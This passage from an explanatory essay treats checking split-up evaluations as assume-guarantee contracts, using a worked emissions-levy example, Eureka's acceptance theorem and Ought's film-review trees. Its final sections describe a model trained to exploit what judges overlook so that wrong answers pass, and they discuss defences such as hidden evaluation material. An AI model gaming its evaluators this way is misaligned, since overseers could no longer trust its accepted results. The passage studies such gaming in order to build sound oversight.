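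Forbidding two judges from changing the same item would not prevent this, because one changed the total and the other the baseline. Wong and colleagues prove the corresponding result for agents that share data, so their system also rejects an agent's change if anything the agent read has changed since the agent started. The contracts in the table avoid the problem more simply, because the figures judge may not alter the list of plants and only the method judge can allow for the closure.

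### The two duties of a step check

A step check examines one split and the way its answers combine. It uses the children's contracts and answers, but not the work behind them. It has two duties:

1. Show that the split supplies every child's assumptions.
2. Show that the children's guarantees together imply the parent's guarantee.

They correspond to two hypotheses of Abadi and Lamport's Composition Theorem.

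In the example, the first duty is to confirm that each judge receives the right documents. If the figures judge doesn't receive the register, it may add up every plant in the inventory, including those too small to pay the levy. The sum would be correct for the plants it included, so rechecking the arithmetic would not reveal the mistake.

The second duty is a calculation. If every guarantee holds but all the errors are in the direction that makes the cut smaller, 2024 emissions could have been as high as 44.22 million tonnes and 2019 emissions as low as 49.75 million. Without the levy, 2024 emissions could then have been as low as 49.25 million, so the cut would be 10.2%. With all the errors reversed, it would be 13.7%. Both figures are between 10% and 14%, so the three passes imply the parent's guarantee.

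If the method judge guarantees only 2% instead of 1%, the cut could be anywhere from 9.3% to 14.6%, and the step check fails even though no judge has made a mistake. The step check also fails if the method judge guarantees only that "the report applies a standard method correctly", because a report could do that and still overlook the cement works.

### How much reading the contracts save

A tree of depth 3 with four children per node has 1 + 4 + 16 + 64 = 85 nodes, of which 64 are leaves and 21 are splits. By the count that Cofer and colleagues use for AGREE, each split needs five checks, one for each child's assumption and one for the parent's guarantee. That makes 105 small checks, and the 64 leaves need their own.

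Without contracts, the person checking a split would have to read everything beneath it: 84 nodes for the root, 20 for each node on the next level and 4 for each on the level after that, or 228 readings in total. With contracts, each person reads only the four children, which makes 84 readings. The total falls by less than two thirds, but the largest job shrinks from 84 nodes to 4. The second saving matters more if the task was split because nobody could judge the whole answer reliably.

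A local check can replace reading a subtree only if other things hold elsewhere. Consider a node just below the root, with 20 nodes beneath it. Its step check shows that it meets its contract *if* its four children meet theirs. To drop the "if", one also needs the following:

- The step checks on those four children are correct.
- All 16 leaves meet their contracts on the inputs they actually received.
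- The node's own assumption holds, which depends on the step check at the root.
- Everyone used the same version of each contract.

A few spot checks do not establish this. If exactly one of the 85 nodes has a faulty check, examining ten at random finds it only 12% of the time.

The conditions also have to stay true. Wong and colleagues record what each verdict depends on. If the publisher revised the inventory, their system would keep the old verdicts on file but stop using them, and every verdict based on them, as premises. If only one leaf's answer changes and no sibling relied on it, at most three step checks need repeating.

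### Why a tree needs no circular rule

In a tree, a parent relies on its children and the children rely on their parent. This sounds circular, but assumptions only pass down and guarantees only pass up:

1. Start from the root's assumption. By the first duty, its children's assumptions hold, then their children's, and so on down to the leaves. This step uses no guarantees.
2. The leaves' assumptions hold, so their guarantees do too. By the second duty, so do the guarantees of the nodes above them, and so on up to the root.

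Siblings may also rely on one another if they do so in a fixed order. For example, the sources judge could first establish which edition of the inventory is current, and the figures judge could then use that edition. Namjoshi and Trefler's non-circular rule allows such a chain. In their proof that the rule is complete, each statement passed along includes everything established so far, so the last judge in the chain can use the first one's result.

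### Two judges who vouch for each other

Suppose the contracts were looser, and the sources judge only has to confirm that the inventory is the official one. The figures judge has to confirm the 2019 total and may rely on the method's baseline. The method judge has to confirm the baseline and may rely on the figures. The inventory lists one power station twice in 2019, under an old name and a new one, which adds 3.0 million tonnes to the total. The true total is 47.0 million tonnes, and the true cut is 6.4%.

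The figures judge compares the total of 50.0 with the baseline of 50.0 and passes the total. The method judge passes the baseline because it equals the 2019 total, as the method requires. Both judges have kept to their contracts, since each number would be right if the other were, but both numbers are wrong.

A careless step check would also approve this split, because every child's assumption appears among the other children's guarantees. The check therefore needs a third question, whether the children rely on one another in a loop. Refusing every loop will exclude some harmless ones, as one would expect from Maier's theorem.

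The simplest repair is to do the subtasks in sequence. If the figures judge goes first and may use only the inventory and the register, it finds the duplicate by comparing them plant by plant. The method judge then starts from 47.0 million tonnes, and the 12% conclusion fails.

Another possibility is to number the rounds of judging and let each judge rely only on the others' verdicts from earlier rounds. This is the one-step lag of Abadi and Lamport's contracts. Rounds suit questions that form a sequence. Suppose the analysts need a baseline for every year from 2015. The figures judge uses the previous year's baseline to spot double counting, and the method judge builds each baseline from the previous year's corrected figures. The sequence is sound if someone has established the figures and the baseline for 2015 independently.

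Rounds do not help in three situations:

- **The first round has no support of its own.** If both judges start from a provisional 50.0, ten rounds of agreement only repeat it. And if one judge can settle a number alone in the first round, that judge could simply have gone first.
- **The judges use each other's current drafts.** Without the lag, two wrong answers can appear in the same round and support each other.
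- **The promise can always wait for another round.** A judge who writes "the method check will confirm this later" is never wrong in any particular round, even if the confirmation never comes.

If no order works and rounds do not help, one judge can handle both subtasks together. Wong and colleagues treat a loop this way, as a single task that needs its own sound check. They add that unverified claims that only support one another are not enough for acceptance.

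### Missing evidence needs an owner and a deadline

Suppose again that the cement works has closed and the report does not mention it. The inventory is accurate, the figures match it, and the method is standard. Whoever combines the verdicts also relies on an unwritten promise that someone will notice if important evidence is missing.

This promise behaves like the liveness property "*c* is eventually 1". While the evaluation continues, someone may still notice, so nobody has yet broken the promise. Abadi and Lamport call such violations "sins of omission". The judges can also rely on one another, as the two copying processes did, if each takes the others' silence to mean that nothing is missing.

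A deadline turns the promise into a safety property, like "the lift comes within three minutes." Without one, the judge who owns the task can always say that the search is still going on. The task also needs an owner, because the argument depends on identifying which component fails first. If the task belongs to everyone and the deadline passes, no single judge has broken its contract.

The method judge's contract could therefore include this clause: "By 1 March, list every plant on the register, with any large change in its output since 2019 and the cause. Until the list is complete, the verdict on the report is inconclusive." The logic that Damera and colleagues use for their robot can express such a clause, because it can require one condition to hold until another becomes true within a time limit. If the register has 40 plants, the list must have 40 lines, so whoever does the step check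 can see that a line is missing without knowing anything about cement. But this check reveals only the kinds of omission that the list was designed for. The list would have no line for a mild winter that reduced every plant's emissions, for example.

Ought's film-review experiment suggests that people are poor at noticing omissions unprompted. It used 49 trees, and 25 of the main claims were false. In a detailed analysis of the errors, Ought found that nine false claims had passed. In eight of these cases, the judges had not noticed that key evidence was missing.

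One false claim was that a reviewer was glad a film's political statement had spread around the world even though China had banned the film. The supporting claims were that the reviewer emphasised the film's politics and was excited that the film was spreading. They did not show that the reviewer was glad about the political statement, and in fact the reviewer was excited about the film's artistic treatment of history.

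Each tree had a critic, but critics could reply only by quoting the review, and no quotation could express this gap. An owner therefore also needs a way to report that something is missing. Ought proposed letting critics make their own claims, but had not yet tested this.

### The acceptance theorem in Eureka

Wong and colleagues give a formal statement of step checks. Suppose a task has input *i* and its children return the answers *y*₁, …, *yₘ*. Their merge rule requires the following to be true for every permitted input and every possible set of answers:

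- If each *yⱼ* is correct for the input that child *j* received, and the merge check accepts the answers, then the combined answer is correct for *i*.

This is the second duty. In the emissions example, the merge check is the calculation with the tolerances. A merge check that accepted a 2% tolerance for the method would violate the rule even if the levy had cut emissions by 12%, because the rule must also cover the cases where the cut was 9.3%.

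The theorem applies to a finite, loop-free graph of tasks. It assumes that every split obeys the merge rule and that the leaf checks are sound. If every leaf check and every merge check has accepted, the answer at the root is correct. The proof is by induction from the leaves up. In the tree of 85 nodes, the 64 leaf answers are correct because sound checks accepted them. By the merge rule, the 16 answers above them are then correct, then the next 4, and finally the root.

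The proof is valid, but most of the practical difficulty lies in its assumptions. Wong and colleagues call the merge rule one of the easiest conditions to omit in practice, and the theorem does not show how to establish it for a particular split. A merge check that rejects everything satisfies the rule, and so does one that ignores the children and judges the whole answer from scratch, so the theorem does not imply that splitting saves any work. Wong and colleagues also state that splitting has no advantage if it uses at least as many resources as doing the task directly, without making success more likely or the checks stronger.

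The first duty does not appear as a separate condition. In their definitions, a function constructs each child's input, and the proof assumes that the child can work with whatever it receives. If the figures judge never received the register, the mistake would have to be found by some check outside the theorem. Checking the two duties separately is safer.

Eureka accepted 3,948 results in testing, each with a certificate. A certificate shows that a check accepted the result, but the theorem also requires the check to have been right. A program can establish this for a formal proof, but it is the hardest thing to establish for a judgement about what would have happened without a levy.

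### Where judges differ from circuits

Words often have several meanings, whereas each signal in a circuit has only one. In one of Ought's trees, the claim was that a film features a group of high-school activists. The quoted evidence called them "kids" and "brats", which could mean teenagers or immature adults. The full review made clear that they were adults, but the judge of that step saw only the quotations. Similarly, "cut emissions" could mean that emissions have fallen since 2019 or that they are lower than they would have been without the levy. If a child uses one meaning and its parent the other, the combined verdict can be wrong even when both judge correctly.

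The best answer to this problem is to define disputed terms once, at the highest node that uses them, and pass the definition down unchanged. One can also give several people the same contract and case, and rewrite the contract if they disagree. That should work for the emissions report, where most terms can be defined with numbers and lists, but less well for judging whether the levy was fair, which is partly a matter of opinion.

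Judges also make mistakes, while the theorem requires checks that never accept a wrong answer. Ought's participants disagreed widely about the same steps, and the results depended heavily on how the researchers combined the ratings. With strict settings that the researchers chose after seeing the data, 10 of the 11 claims that passed were true, but 14 of the 24 true claims were rejected. With two other settings, only 60% of the claims that passed were true.

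Adding up the error rates of the checks gives an upper bound on the chance of any mistake, as it does for components that work only with some probability. If the check at each of the 85 nodes has a 0.1% chance of passing wrong work, the chance of accepting a wrong answer at the root is at most 8.5%. But stricter judges also reject more good answers. If each check independently rejects 1% of correct work, a fully correct report passes all 85 only 43% of the time. Allowing inconclusive verdicts and getting second opinions would recover some of the correct reports that were rejected.

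If copies of one language model do all the judging, they may make the same mistakes, so a second opinion from another copy may add little. Aircraft designers have the same concern about backup computers. When the tools of Cofer and colleagues duplicate a component, they add a requirement that the copies run on different hardware. An evaluation tree could have a similar clause requiring the second judge to be a person or a model from another developer. Independence is harder to check for models than for computers, because two models may have learned the same misconception from similar training data. The clause therefore needs a test, such as planting known errors and counting how often both judges miss the same one.

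The most serious difference is that training can push a model towards whatever answers pass, whereas a circuit is not optimized against its specification. This would not matter if the checks were sound, because they would then accept no wrong answer, however it was found. An error rate measured on ordinary answers does not give this guarantee. If a check wrongly passes 1% of bad answers, a model that submits 100 independent bad answers has about a 63% chance of getting at least one through, and a model that has learned what the judge overlooks may need only one attempt.

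A partial defence is to keep some of the evaluation secret. Wong and colleagues prove that an agent's work does not depend on the hidden evaluation material if nothing the agent can observe depends on it. They also derive a test, which is to change the hidden material, rerun the agent with the same random choices, and confirm that the record of its work is identical. Hiding the files is not enough if the agent can find the same material through a search engine.

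The proof does not cover an agent whose designers already used the hidden material or, by the same reasoning, one that trained on the judge's verdicts. The contracts cannot be secret, because whoever does a subtask needs to know what to deliver. Evaluators can still hide which steps a fresh judge will re-examine and which planted errors the tests contain. Proofs and exact calculations should replace judgement wherever possible, since training against a sound check cannot make it accept a wrong answer.
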